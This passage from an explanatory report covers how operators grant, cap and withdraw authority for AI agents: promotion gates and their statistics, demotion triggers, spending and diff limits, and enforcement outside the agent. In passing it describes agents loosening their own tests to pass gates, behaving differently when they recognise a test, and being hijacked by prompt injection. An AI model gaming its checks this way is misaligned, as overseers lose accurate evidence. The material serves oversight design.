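The Agentic Trust Framework, from an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance, sets broader requirements for promotion. It has four levels, from "Intern" to "Principal", and an agent must pass gates for performance, security validation, business value, incident record and governance to advance. Business value is a useful addition. If the shop merges three small changes a week, moving to level 4 saves only a few minutes of approval time, which hardly seems worth even a small new risk.

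Unlike the other evidence, a working rollback limits the damage from a mistake without making one less likely. The Cloud Security Alliance wants operators to test their recovery plans every quarter, and *Soei* makes automatic revocation part of the gate for its highest level, where an agent may merge and deploy unattended. The shop can easily check its rollback by having an engineer merge a harmless change, undo it and time how long the undo takes. If nobody can find the command to undo the change, the agent isn't ready for level 4, however good its record is.

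A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For level 4, the shop might argue that a bad small merge can do only limited harm. It would support this by showing that the repository blocks the agent's merges to the payment and login code, that tests cover the checkout page, and that engineers can undo a merge in five minutes. People can challenge each part separately. For example, someone may notice that a library update can change how the payment code behaves without editing that code. The argument then fails, even if the agent has 200 successful merges. Neither AWS nor Weber and Taneja require a safety case. It takes more work than a score, but it is the only condition in the table that requires someone to explain why the evidence is relevant to the new permission.

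### Who may supply the evidence

A coding agent often writes tests as well as code. If the shop's promotion gate depends on changes passing their tests, and the agent can edit those tests, the agent produces the evidence for its own promotion. Even without trying to cheat, it may "repair" a failing test by loosening it, which raises its success rate.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* has the most developed rules on this. It separates an agent's performance from the authority that performance may justify, with several steps in between:

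1. The person or organisation that the agent works for sets a ceiling on its authority.
2. Tests, logs and reviews provide possible evidence.
3. A piece of evidence counts only if it is valid, meaning authentic and in date, and also applicable to the agent and its conditions now.
4. The evidence that counts supports specific claims, such as "this model follows its order limits".
5. A policy determines how much of the authority under the ceiling those claims justify.

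In the paper's notation, the evidence that counts at time *t* is

E*ₜ = {e ∈ Eₜ : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)},

where Eₜ is all the evidence available and Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The two tests are separate because old results can be genuine and still be irrelevant. If the shop tested its agent in April and switched to a new payment provider in May, the April results are still authentic, but they don't show how the agent handles the new provider.

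The agent may ask for more authority and propose new skills for evaluation. Its behaviour can count as evidence once something else has recorded it. But the agent can't decide whether the evidence is sufficient or change its own ceiling. The paper's suggested sources of evidence include protected execution logs, hidden tests, adversarial tests, risk software and human review. These can belong to the same organisation as the agent, as long as the agent can't approve its own evidence or promotion. The shop could keep the gate's tests in a repository that the agent can't write to, and count undone merges from the repository's log instead of the agent's summary.

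AWS's score only partly meets this standard. Its compliance measure depends partly on the reasoning the agent gives before acting, and an agent can give good reasons for a bad action. But AWS also adds made-up cases to the agent's live work and checks which tools the agent uses and in what order, rather than what it writes about them. Those results are much harder for the agent to influence.

Success in a sandbox is also better evidence for some claims than for others. In the assurance paper's example, an agent trades with pretend money. Its success supports claims about its strategy and about staying within limits, but is weaker evidence about partly filled orders, provider failures or irreversible losses. The paper therefore recommends moving next to small, closely watched live actions, preferably reversible ones, rather than straight to the full ceiling. It also acknowledges that an agent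 able to recognise a test may behave differently in real use, and that the paper's rules don't account for this.

### Triggers for demotion

Some events should move an agent down immediately. AWS demotes an agent after a detected prompt injection, and *HAIF* does so after any critical error. *HAIF* also lets any team member trigger a demotion without formal approval. In the shop, the support worker who first hears from angry customers can then return the agent to level 3 without finding the lead engineer.

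For ordinary errors, demotion should depend on the error rate, since even a good agent makes some mistakes. Weber and Taneja demote a skill when its correction rate exceeds a set limit, or when the system's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs becomes too high. *HAIF* waits until the error rate has exceeded its threshold for two cycles in a row. Suppose the shop checks windows of 20 outputs and demotes the agent if people correct four or more. An agent whose true correction rate is a steady 5% will reach that limit by chance in about 1.6% of windows. Requiring two bad windows in a row reduces this to about 1 in 4,000. But if the agent has deteriorated and 30% of its outputs now need correction, waiting for the second window delays demotion by another 20 outputs, which is acceptable for library updates but much too slow for refunds.

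tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog, adds softer triggers that call for a person's attention without an automatic demotion. They include a gradual rise in the rate at which people override the agent, a new type of operation in its log, and a cluster of similar errors that are each too small to matter. A team should look at these within 24 hours. This is a good use of human judgment, because a new operation may be a sign of trouble or just a new kind of bug.

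An agent can also lose authority when it has done nothing wrong. *HAIF* demotes an agent if the team no longer has enough people to check its work. In a simulated trading system built for *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, the evidence for unsupervised trading came from normal markets. When the test switched to an unfamiliar market, that evidence no longer applied, even though the model, prompt and tools stayed the same. The system cut the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000, ended live trading and allowed the agent only to propose orders. It restored the earlier authority when normal conditions returned. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent kept trading live after the same change, with a limit of $5,000 per order. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much risk to accept when the evidence no longer applies.

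Demotion has to work even if the agent is malfunctioning, so tianpan.co puts the mechanism in a separate service that can restore the earlier settings by itself. AWS does much the same with a gateway between the agent and its tools. Demotion adds a rule to the gateway that forbids certain actions, and this works whether or not the agent cooperates.

Actions that are already under way are harder to stop. Suppose the shop's agent returns to level 3 while one of its merges is waiting in a queue. If the queue checks only that the merge had permission when it joined, the merge still goes through. The assurance paper numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches that number to every approved action. The number changes whenever the authority does, and the gateway rejects any action with an old number. In the simulation, the gateway stopped an outdated order before it reached the broker.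 Once a real broker or bank has accepted an action, however, a later demotion can't reverse it.

Attackers can also exploit fast demotion. AWS looks for known phrases that suggest prompt injection, and one match blocks the action and lowers the agent's trust score. If detection also demotes the agent, anyone who can file a bug report may be able to take away its permissions by pasting in a suspicious sentence. The assurance paper calls this an authority-denial attack and recommends acting at once on a confirmed breach but seeking more evidence when the signs are ambiguous. The shop could stop work on the suspicious report and let the agent continue its other work, which would be safer than ignoring the warning sign and less disruptive than demoting the agent every time.

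How far to demote an agent depends on what went wrong. AWS says only that the agent "moves down". If that means one tier, a T4 agent that an attacker has taken over could still execute and modify things in T3. AWS has a separate emergency stop that blocks every tool, typically within seconds, which seems a better response to a suspected takeover than demotion by one tier.

Weber and Taneja require a demoted agent to meet every promotion condition again and receive a new authorisation before it moves back up. AWS doesn't say whether the 50-action window restarts after a demotion. If it doesn't, an agent that lost its tier over safety could still have a total above 96, and it would regain full access as soon as its safety score recovered. Requiring a new signature would prevent that and give the shop a reason to find out what happened before restoring access.

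### After a change of model, prompt or tools

If an organization replaces an agent's underlying model, the agent keeps its name, its password and its supervised record of 200 successful merges, but a different system will make the next merge. Every set of rules covered here therefore has to specify how much of the old record still counts.

*Soei* replays a fixed set of tasks and demotes the agent if the results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. AWS's release test serves a similar purpose, but its listed triggers are changes to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions. If the shop's supplier updates the model without changing its name, nothing in the shop's files changes and the test may never run. When safety falls, AWS restores the last version that passed. This would bring back the old prompt but not a model that the supplier has already replaced.

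The other gap arises when a new version passes. AWS keeps one trust record per agent and mentions no reset after a release. Without one, the new version would start with a window full of the previous version's actions. An agent in T4 could have full access from its first action under a new prompt because of the previous version's score.

A full reset would solve that, but it could prevent promotion altogether. The shop requires 200 approved small changes to reach level 4 and caps merges at ten a day, so the agent needs at least 20 working days to qualify. If engineers adjust the prompt every two weeks and each adjustment resets the count, the agent will never qualify. Engineers would also have a reason to put off improving the prompt.

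*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* sets out three responses between which an operator can choose, or which it can combine:

- **Requalify first:** the agent falls back to a sandbox, to recommendations or to acting with approval until there is new evidence.
- **Keep what still has support:** the agent retains only the permissions whose evidence the change didn't affect.
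- **Rely on evidence that covers the change:** the agent retains its authority if the earlier tests explicitly allowed for this kind of change.

When the model changes, the shop should probably move merging back to level 3. The agent can still read code and write proposals, because those permissions never depended on how reliable its merges were. If the only change is a corrected spelling in the prompt, rerunning the fixed tests is enough. Adding a tool calls for more care than the size of the change suggests. If the agent gains a way to email customers, its record contains no evidence about emails, so that permission should start at the lowest level even if nothing else changes.

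Some agents also change themselves by saving memories, writing new skills or revising their own instructions. These changes happen without an engineer making a release that could trigger a test. The assurance paper treats them like any other change, with one check to determine whether the new version is fit to run and another to determine what it may do. Until both are complete, the new version stays in quarantine or restricted to a learning area. A better skill does not give the agent more authority. This is the right rule because an agent that has taught itself to edit the customer database is more capable and may be more dangerous.

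The paper tested a change of model, but not a self-modifying agent or gradual promotion from a low starting point. When the simulated trading system received a different model, the old model's test results stopped counting and the agent's authority shrank. Changing only a dashboard's colour theme affected neither. The same project produced the design, the software and the tests, so the results are evidence that the software followed its rules, not that the rules prevent losses. Like every scheme of this kind, this one can respond only to changes that a person or system has detected.

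### When nobody asks for a change

Most of the time, an agent is neither in crisis nor awaiting promotion. The operator's default then determines what happens, and two reasonable defaults have opposite effects.

GitLab, which sells tools for building and releasing software, makes whoever wants to keep an agent's limits justify them once the agent has passed a threshold. The team sets this threshold first, such as a success rate over enough cases. Passing it doesn't widen the agent's autonomy automatically, but at regular reviews someone has to answer the question "why hasn't autonomy widened here?"

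The case for giving an agent more autonomy is that unnecessary supervision wastes time in ways that are easy to overlook. If an engineer spends the morning approving 30 harmless library updates, no incident report records the lost time. People also stop reading requests that are always fine, and GitLab warns that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none because it creates false confidence. Its example is a company where people could no longer keep up with reviewing code written by agents. The first automated reviewer was noisy and sometimes wrong, and engineers stopped trusting it. A later trial with a few teams caught problems that people had missed, so the company extended it and eventually had an agent attempt the fixes before a person gave the final check. GitLab gives no figures, so the example illustrates gradual widening more than it supports it.

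Every grant of autonomy can have an expiry date by default. After that date, any permission above "act after approval" returns to that level until a named person renews it, so an agent that everyone has forgotten loses authority instead of keeping it.

Expiry dates on permissions protect the shop from slow changes that trigger no alarm. The engineer who approved level 4 may have left, code that was once harmless may now calculate sales tax, and the supplier may have replaced the model twice. When a permission comes up for renewal, someone has to check whether it still makes sense. These checks take time. A shop with three agents and six classes of action, each renewed quarterly, has 72 renewals a year, more than one a week. People may start renewing without checking, as can happen with any approval. Useful work also slows down needlessly if a permission expires while the person responsible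 for it is on holiday.

For some kinds of work, it is doubtful that an agent with a good record should normally move up, although GitLab's question implies that it should. AWS says on its public-sector blog that it expects most production systems to spend a long time under supervision and many never to become fully autonomous. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives an example in which giving an agent more autonomy and keeping it supervised are both legitimate. A team lets an agent update libraries by itself but requires a person to approve its plan for any change to the login code. After a quarter, the updates have caused no incidents, but two login changes have raised serious questions. The team widens the permission for library updates and confirms the approval requirement for login changes. It records both as versioned decisions so that neither depends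 on one engineer's habits.

The two defaults also guard against different mistakes, and an operator can use both. GitLab's question suits frequent actions that are easy to undo, where a record builds up quickly and too much checking is the likelier error. Expiry suits rare or permanent actions, where a quarter without incidents may mean only that nothing difficult came up. The shop could ask every month why library updates still need approval, and let the agent's permission to delete customer records lapse every 90 days. If it has to choose one default, expiry is safer, because forgetting to revisit a permission then leads to some extra reviewing rather than an agent with permissions that nobody remembers granting.

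## How much evidence a gate needs

The shop's gate for level 4 requires 200 approved small changes with at most two undone. Like most thresholds in published schemes, these are round numbers that somebody chose. A short calculation can show whether they are strict enough for the number of bad merges the shop can tolerate.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its cases, and each case is independent of the others. The agent gets through one case without failing with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets through *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention, 95% confidence, is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

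*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

An agent that gets one case in 17 wrong could therefore still handle fifty cases without an error. To rule out an error rate one-tenth as high, the shop needs about ten times as many error-free cases.

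Taneja and Weber, who also wrote *The Digital Apprentice*, apply this formula in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) to agents that earn the right to act without approval. They criticise the common rule of ten clean approvals, which can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. They also warn against reading the 25.9% as the chance that the next action fails. Someone with no earlier view of the agent would put that chance at 1 in 12, or about 8%.

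The shop's gate allows two failures in 200, and the matching calculation gives an upper limit of about 3.1% on the failure rate. At ten merges a day and 250 working days a year, that rate would mean 78 bad merges a year. The agent may be far better than this, but passing the gate doesn't establish that.

### How an unreliable agent passes

An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance of passing a gate that requires 50 clean cases. If it can try again in ten separate 50-case windows, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.364)¹⁰, or about 99%. Repeated checking is enough to produce this result, even if nobody cheats. A scheme that recalculates a score after every action, as AWS's does, checks far more than ten times, although its windows overlap, so the checks aren't independent.

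Taneja and Weber's gate has a version of this problem. It requires a run of consecutive approvals, and a rejection resets the count to zero. For a tolerable failure rate of 2%, the run is 149, and they calculate that an agent needs 965 approvals on average to complete it. They present this as what an agent needs to earn autonomy, but the figure is for an agent that fails exactly 2% of the time, which is the rate the gate is supposed to rule out. The 95% confidence applies only to a single attempt, so with unlimited attempts that agent will eventually be promoted too. The rule does make worse agents wait longer, since by the same formula an agent that fails 0.5% of the time needs about 222 approvals.

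Running many gates at once has the same effect. Taneja and Weber point out that an operator with 100 permissions, each with a 5% risk of a wrong promotion, should expect about five wrong promotions. This assumes the worst case, in which every agent is right at the limit, but few operators would be able to rule that out.

### Fixing the plan, or paying for each look

The simplest remedy is to decide before the trial starts how many cases to require, of what kinds, how many failures to allow and how many attempts to permit. With a limit of 2%, the shop could require 149 clean cases, or 236 with one failure allowed. If it wants to permit ten attempts and still keep the total risk of a wrong promotion at 5%, it can give each attempt a tenth of that risk, which means requiring 263 clean cases per attempt.

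In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) make the same demand in a stricter setting. They study tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, where a clean record means the agent never succeeds. Their basic guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the number of tests and the pass rule before seeing any results. An evaluator who chooses them afterwards must recalculate the error rate for the combined procedure.

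A **sequential test** lets the shop look after every case without losing the guarantee. One standard version keeps a running score that starts at 1. To compare an unacceptable failure rate of 2% with a hoped-for rate of 0.5%, the shop would:

- multiply the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, after each clean case
- multiply it by 0.005/0.02, or one quarter, after each failure
- promote the agent if the score ever reaches 20.

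For an agent that fails 2% of the time, the average score stays at 1 however long the test runs, because 0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1. A score that can't go below zero and averages 1 can reach 20 in at most one record out of 20, so the 5% limit holds however often the shop checks the score. An agent that never fails needs 198 cases instead of 149, but a failure adds about 91 clean cases to the requirement instead of wiping out the record.

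Sequential tests can also save time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, describes one that compares two robot control policies in 10 to 50 trials. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials for the same error rates because it could stop early when the difference was obvious.

The other remedy is to require a longer record where errors do more harm. Taneja and Weber suggest tolerating a 10% failure rate for documentation edits, which takes 29 clean cases, and 2% for merges and library changes, which takes 149. For deployments, repository deletions and other severe actions, they consider no record long enough, since a good history doesn't make a permanent loss recoverable. This grouping is a proposal, and their own product applies one threshold to everything.

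It is better to start from the damage the shop can tolerate, as they also recommend. If it can accept five bad merges a year out of 2,500, the limit is 0.2% and the gate needs 1,497 clean cases, which take about 150 working days to supervise at ten a day. Many shops would rather accept more bad merges, which is legitimate once they know the numbers.

Strict gates also reject good agents. An agent that fails 1% of the time, half the 2% limit, completes 149 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports an extreme case. Its gate gave no false assurances only because it gave no assurances at all, even though the target was to certify at least 80% of the time in clean conditions.

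### When failures are rare and serious

Cars show the problem clearly because people already drive fairly safely. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applies the same formula to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the rate for self-driving cars is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

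That is the easiest case because it assumes nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release. They are more hopeful about crashes and injuries, which are common enough to measure in a few million miles if the cars perform perfectly.

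A car that completes a gate of 50,000 test miles without a crash has a crash rate below 3 in 50,000 miles, or about 6,000 per 100 million. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the gate rules out only cars that crash more than about 32 times as often as people. A car that crashes ten times as often as people would still pass 39% of the time. For deaths, the gate rules out only rates more than about 5,500 times the human rate, so it provides almost no evidence there. It does catch terrible cars, since one that crashes every 10,000 miles on average would pass less than 1% of the time. To show that a car has no more reported crashes per mile than human drivers, the gate would need about 1.6 million crash-free miles.

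Engineers met this problem in aircraft long before self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They ask what someone with no earlier beliefs about a program should expect after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

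*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50% if the tester had no strong earlier beliefs about the system's reliability. For the same chance of a billion more hours, the tester would first need a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Strong earlier beliefs would shorten the test, but they need evidence too, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that good engineering practice or a developer's past successes can supply enough.

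Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less as testing goes on. In test data for a command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, and the rest show up so rarely that each takes a long time to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and then some of the earlier test record no longer applies.

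### What has to be true for the formula to work

The calculation assumes that cases are independent, that the tasks stay the same and that someone sees every failure. All three assumptions can easily be false for an agent's record.

If the shop's 50 clean changes were five batches of ten nearly identical library updates, and each batch would have worked or failed as a whole, the shop has only five independent cases, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 5.8% to 45%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes why software failures cluster. Difficult inputs tend to arrive together, and one error can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next error more likely. This could happen when an agent saves a wrong note to its memory.

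Salako and Zhao find that assuming that results are independent can make safety claims too optimistic, and that a record with some failures occasionally justifies more confidence than a perfect one. This is because a perfect record may be one long lucky streak, while a few isolated failures are evidence that the agent's results don't come in streaks. The shop can reduce the problem by drawing its cases from different weeks and parts of the code, and by counting a batch as one case.

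When an agent's tasks change, its record becomes less valuable as evidence but may still count for something. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven in one city through the winter and will continue in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 clean summer ones, and adding more winter driving soon stops helping. This is a favourable case, because the car stays the same and the conditions probably get easier. A promotion often moves an agent from library updates to harder work, and then nobody can claim with 90% confidence that the new tasks are no more dangerous.

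If reviewers notice only half of the agent's failures, 50 apparently clean cases leave a failure rate of 11.6% possible, twice the limit that would apply if they noticed every failure. Some failures also appear late, such as a sales-tax error that nobody finds until the accounts are due. A bigger sample doesn't fix this, because the extra cases go through the same faulty check. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to whether the testing system correctly recognises a failure. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can prove, since that depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

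Even a perfect calculation covers only the agent's failures under review. The agent might behave differently without a reviewer, and no number of supervised cases can rule that out.

### If the gate only has to justify the next step

The shop could reasonably reply that it only needs to know whether it can let the agent merge unsupervised this week. It doesn't need to prove the agent safe for the next ten years. If the week goes well, the longer record can support a slightly larger step.

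Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, develop this idea for new types of system. The operator keeps the early rollout small enough for its risk to be acceptable, and uses safe operation as evidence for expanding it. The method calculates a minimum chance that the system will run without failure over a limited future period, and ties each stage of the rollout to that figure (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). The calculation can include earlier evidence about how the developers built and tested the system.

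By the 1993 formula, someone who knows only that an agent has made 200 clean merges should put the chance that the next 20 are all clean at 200/220, or 91%. The chance for the next 2,000 is only 9%. At ten merges a day, two more days of work is therefore a modest risk, but a year of work, or about 2,000 merges, would probably include at least one bad merge.

But dividing the year into small steps doesn't make a failure less likely overall. If the shop always extends its record by a tenth, each step has a 91% chance of going well, but the chance of getting from 200 merges to 30,000 without a failure is 200/30,000, or less than 1%. The benefit is that the shop can stop after the first failure, while the agent still has limited freedom. So the reply works only if the shop can tolerate that failure, notices it before taking the next step and stops, and if each step involves much the same work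 as the last.

A clean test record covers a limited number of attempts in real use, and that number depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages, such as an agent setting up its own servers. The agent tries each stage ten times in tests and always fails. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in real use. The record covers 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

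An agent that starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row, while one that saves its progress can collect them one at a time. If the chance *p* of passing each stage is small, the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*⁴ for the first agent and (*Bp*)⁴/24 for the second, so the second agent's chance grows much faster with *B*. Both results also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't confirm.

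Some operators already plan to widen permissions one class of action at a time. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent system for scientific computing in which a person approves every job submission. Its developers would let the agent resubmit repaired jobs by itself only after seeing evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction, but they don't say how much evidence they would need. Allowing resubmission would be a good small step toward autonomy if a failed job wastes only some computing time.

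Small steps don't help when even one failure would be unacceptable. If the shop's agent permanently deletes the customer database on its first unsupervised day, the shop gains little from stopping it on the second. Self-driving cars pose a similar problem, because even the early stages put pedestrians at risk who never agreed to take part. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for instance, never let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so in practice designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. The shop can't observe 30,000 error-free refunds before letting its agent issue one, but it can limit the loss from a wrong refund to $50.

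## Daily caps, spending limits and limits on the size of a change

Any promotion gate, however strict, will sometimes promote the wrong agent. A cap limits how much that agent can do before someone notices the mistake.

Suppose the shop has a support agent that can issue 20 refunds a day without asking, each up to $50, and someone audits the refunds once a week. The worst-case exposure is

actions per day × largest loss per action × days until someone notices = 20 × $50 × 7 = $7,000.

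To lose that much, the agent would have to get every refund wrong, at the full amount, starting right after an audit. The likely loss is much smaller. If the agent passed a gate that allowed two failures in 200 cases, its failure rate is probably below 3.1%. At 3.1%, it would make about four wrong refunds a week and lose at most $220. That estimate assumes the agent's record is a good guide to its future performance, while the $7,000 maximum applies whatever the record. An owner who can't afford to lose $7,000 should therefore change the limits, however good the record is. Auditing every day would reduce the maximum loss to $1,000, about the same as keeping the weekly audit and allowing only three refunds a day.

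The number of days is the least certain part of the formula. If the auditor needs two days to get through the list, the exposure is $9,000. If she reads only ten of the week's 140 refunds and 5% of them are wrong, she has a 59% chance of missing all the wrong ones. A fault that rare costs at most $350 a week, so it can run for a while without doing much damage. If the auditor can't recognise the error at all, for example when customers falsely claim that their parcels never arrived, the losses can continue indefinitely, up to the cap each day.

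The formula also works better for refunds than for merges. Each wrong refund can cost another $50, but once a bad merge has broken the checkout page, a second one can't do much more damage to it. If the shop takes in $400 an hour, six hours with a broken checkout cost up to $2,400, whether the agent may merge five changes a day or fifty. A lower cap makes a bad merge less likely on any given day, but an alarm for when orders stop would do more to limit its cost.

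### Who enforces the limit

If a limit is only written in the agent's instructions, the agent may ignore it by mistake or because an attacker told it to. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs coding agents automatically on a repository, enforces its limits outside the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that GitHub designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to read, write and send things it shouldn't. The agent has read-only access and records its requested changes in a file. A separate job with write permission checks the requests against the limits and carries out the ones that pass.

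The limits are only as secure as the settings file that contains them. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lists an attack in which someone changes a maximum from 1 to −1, which means unlimited. The system stores a fingerprint of the settings to detect such edits. The specification also acknowledges the remaining risk that the agent produces something plausible but inappropriate within its limits, which no maximum prevents.

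These are some of the defaults, which whoever sets up the workflow can change:

| What the limit covers | Default |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per run | 1 |
| Tasks assigned to other agents per run | 1 |
| Other workflows started per run | 1 |
| Comments on specific lines of code per run | 10 |
| Files in one pull request | 100 |
| Size of one patch | 1,024 KB, later raised to 4,096 KB |
| Running time of the agent | 20 minutes |

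### Limits on actions, money and recipients

The limit on assigning tasks prevents agents from multiplying. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. The fifth round alone would add 243 agents. With a maximum of one, each round adds one agent. GitHub also enforces a ten-second wait between assignments, which users can't turn off.

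Spending limits work in much the same way. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, lets the owner of an agent's wallet set several limits at once. Its example allows $100 per payment, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month. The longer limits matter most when nobody is watching. At $500 a day, an agent would spend $15,000 in a 30-day month, but the monthly limit stops it at $5,000. An owner who checks once a week could lose up to $2,000 between checks, instead of the $3,500 that the daily limit alone would allow.

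Circle counts spending over a rolling window. If the count reset at midnight, an agent could spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. To change a limit, the owner has to enter a code that Circle sends by email, which protects the limit only if the agent can't read that mailbox.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets the user limit how much an agent can spend per call and per session, and the agent can't change either limit. A session limit doesn't cap a day's spending unless something also limits the number of sessions. With a limit of $10 a session, an agent that starts 200 sessions in a day can spend $2,000.

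Limiting who can receive the money also helps. Circle supports lists of allowed and blocked recipients. An allowlist is much safer, because a thief can create a new address in seconds that won't be on any blocklist. Coinbase's agents can pay only for services that use x402, a system for paid requests between machines, and can't send money to an address of their choice. The shop could similarly send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. This would prevent a stranger from profiting by tricking the agent, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest customer.

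### Limits on files, and when to stop

GitHub's file and patch limits are loose. At 40 characters a line, 1,024 KB is about 26,000 lines, far more than anyone would review in one sitting, but workflows that produce large generated files still hit the limit, and the default went up to four times that size. A limit like this catches an agent that has gone badly wrong, such as one that commits an entire folder of downloaded data, but it won't keep a change small enough to review.

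The list of protected files is stricter. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the system by default refuses any change to files that declare a project's libraries, to the agent's own instructions, or to security settings. The owner can instead have the system open an issue, so that a person reviews the proposed change before applying it. The owner can also set an allowlist. Every file in the change must then be on it, and the protected-file check still applies.

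These defaults would stop the shop's coding agent from updating libraries, one of its main jobs, because an update means editing a file that declares them. That is inconvenient but reasonable, because a compromised library can affect the payment code too. The shop could let the agent write the update and have a person apply it. Or it could lift the protection for that one file, but it would then need to rely on its tests.

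Another kind of limit stops an agent after something fails. If GitHub's system can't push the agent's code, it cancels the agent's remaining outputs so that, for example, the agent doesn't post a comment announcing a fix that isn't there. The shop might stop all refunds by its support agent after three rejected payments in a row. But many harmful actions don't cause a failure. The payment system could process all 140 wrong refunds without an error, so results such as a jump in the refund rate or in complaints should also trigger a stop.

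### A repair scheme with several caps

Bernstein, a software project that runs coding agents, combines several of these limits in a design for repairing code that fails its automated tests. Bernstein's *Autofix escalation ladder* sorts failures into four levels and uses the lowest one that fits:

| Level | Failure | Response | Cost cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Formatting errors | Software fixes them and pushes the result | $0 |
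| 1 | One test file, at most 30 changed lines, in a file the pull request already changes | An agent makes one attempt, and a person reviews the diff | $0.20 |
| 2 | Several files that the pull request changes | A repair agent and a testing agent get one attempt each, and a person must approve | $0.80 |
| 3 | Files that the pull request didn't change | Stop and leave a comment for a person | $0 |

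The owner also sets a cap for each pull request, which is $1 in the sample settings. If a level's cap is higher than the owner's cap, the repair doesn't start.

So far this is mostly a plan. According to the documentation, levels 1 and 2 can recognise their failures but can't yet repair them, and the whole scheme is off by default. The documentation provides no evidence that a 30-line limit or a 20-cent budget leads to better repairs. The levels are also fixed, so an agent doesn't earn promotion from one to the next.

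The documentation recommends switching the scheme on after three pull requests have run clean, which is a small gate. By the formula from the previous section, three clean cases rule out only failure rates above 63%, so preventing harm depends almost entirely on the caps and the human review. The cost caps limit the money spent producing a repair but not the damage it can do, so a 20-cent repair can still break the checkout page.

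### Why a small diff can do great damage

A diff limit is useful because people can read 20 lines properly, and engineers can find a mistake faster if something breaks later. But the number of lines is a poor measure of a change's effect.

Suppose a rule in the shop's database lets customers read only their own orders. While fixing a bug that hides some orders from the customers who placed them, the agent changes the rule to let customers read all orders. Every customer can now read every other customer's name, address and purchases. The tests still pass because they check only that customers can see their own orders. The change alters one line, so it would satisfy the shop's 20-line limit, Bernstein's 30-line limit and GitHub's file limit.

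The same limits can block harmless work. If the agent renames a function that 40 files use, the diff may run to hundreds of lines, but the code does what it did before. A person would have to approve the renaming, while the riskier change to the access rule would need no approval.

The shop can fix part of this by protecting the files that contain its access rules. GitHub's default list wouldn't necessarily cover them, because it relies largely on common file names and folders. An allowlist is also safer here, since any new file containing access rules would start out off-limits. The shop could also run a test after every merge that logs in as one customer and tries to read another customer's order. The test would fail on the one-line change and pass on the renaming.

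### Counting across runs and agents

A limit on each run or each agent does little to limit the total. GitHub's default allows one pull request per run, so if the workflow runs whenever someone opens an issue, 50 issues could lead to 50 pull requests. GitHub has an optional limit on how often each user can start runs, but by default it exempts anyone with write access to the repository. Bernstein's sample cap of $1 per pull request has the same problem, since 200 failing pull requests could cost $200.

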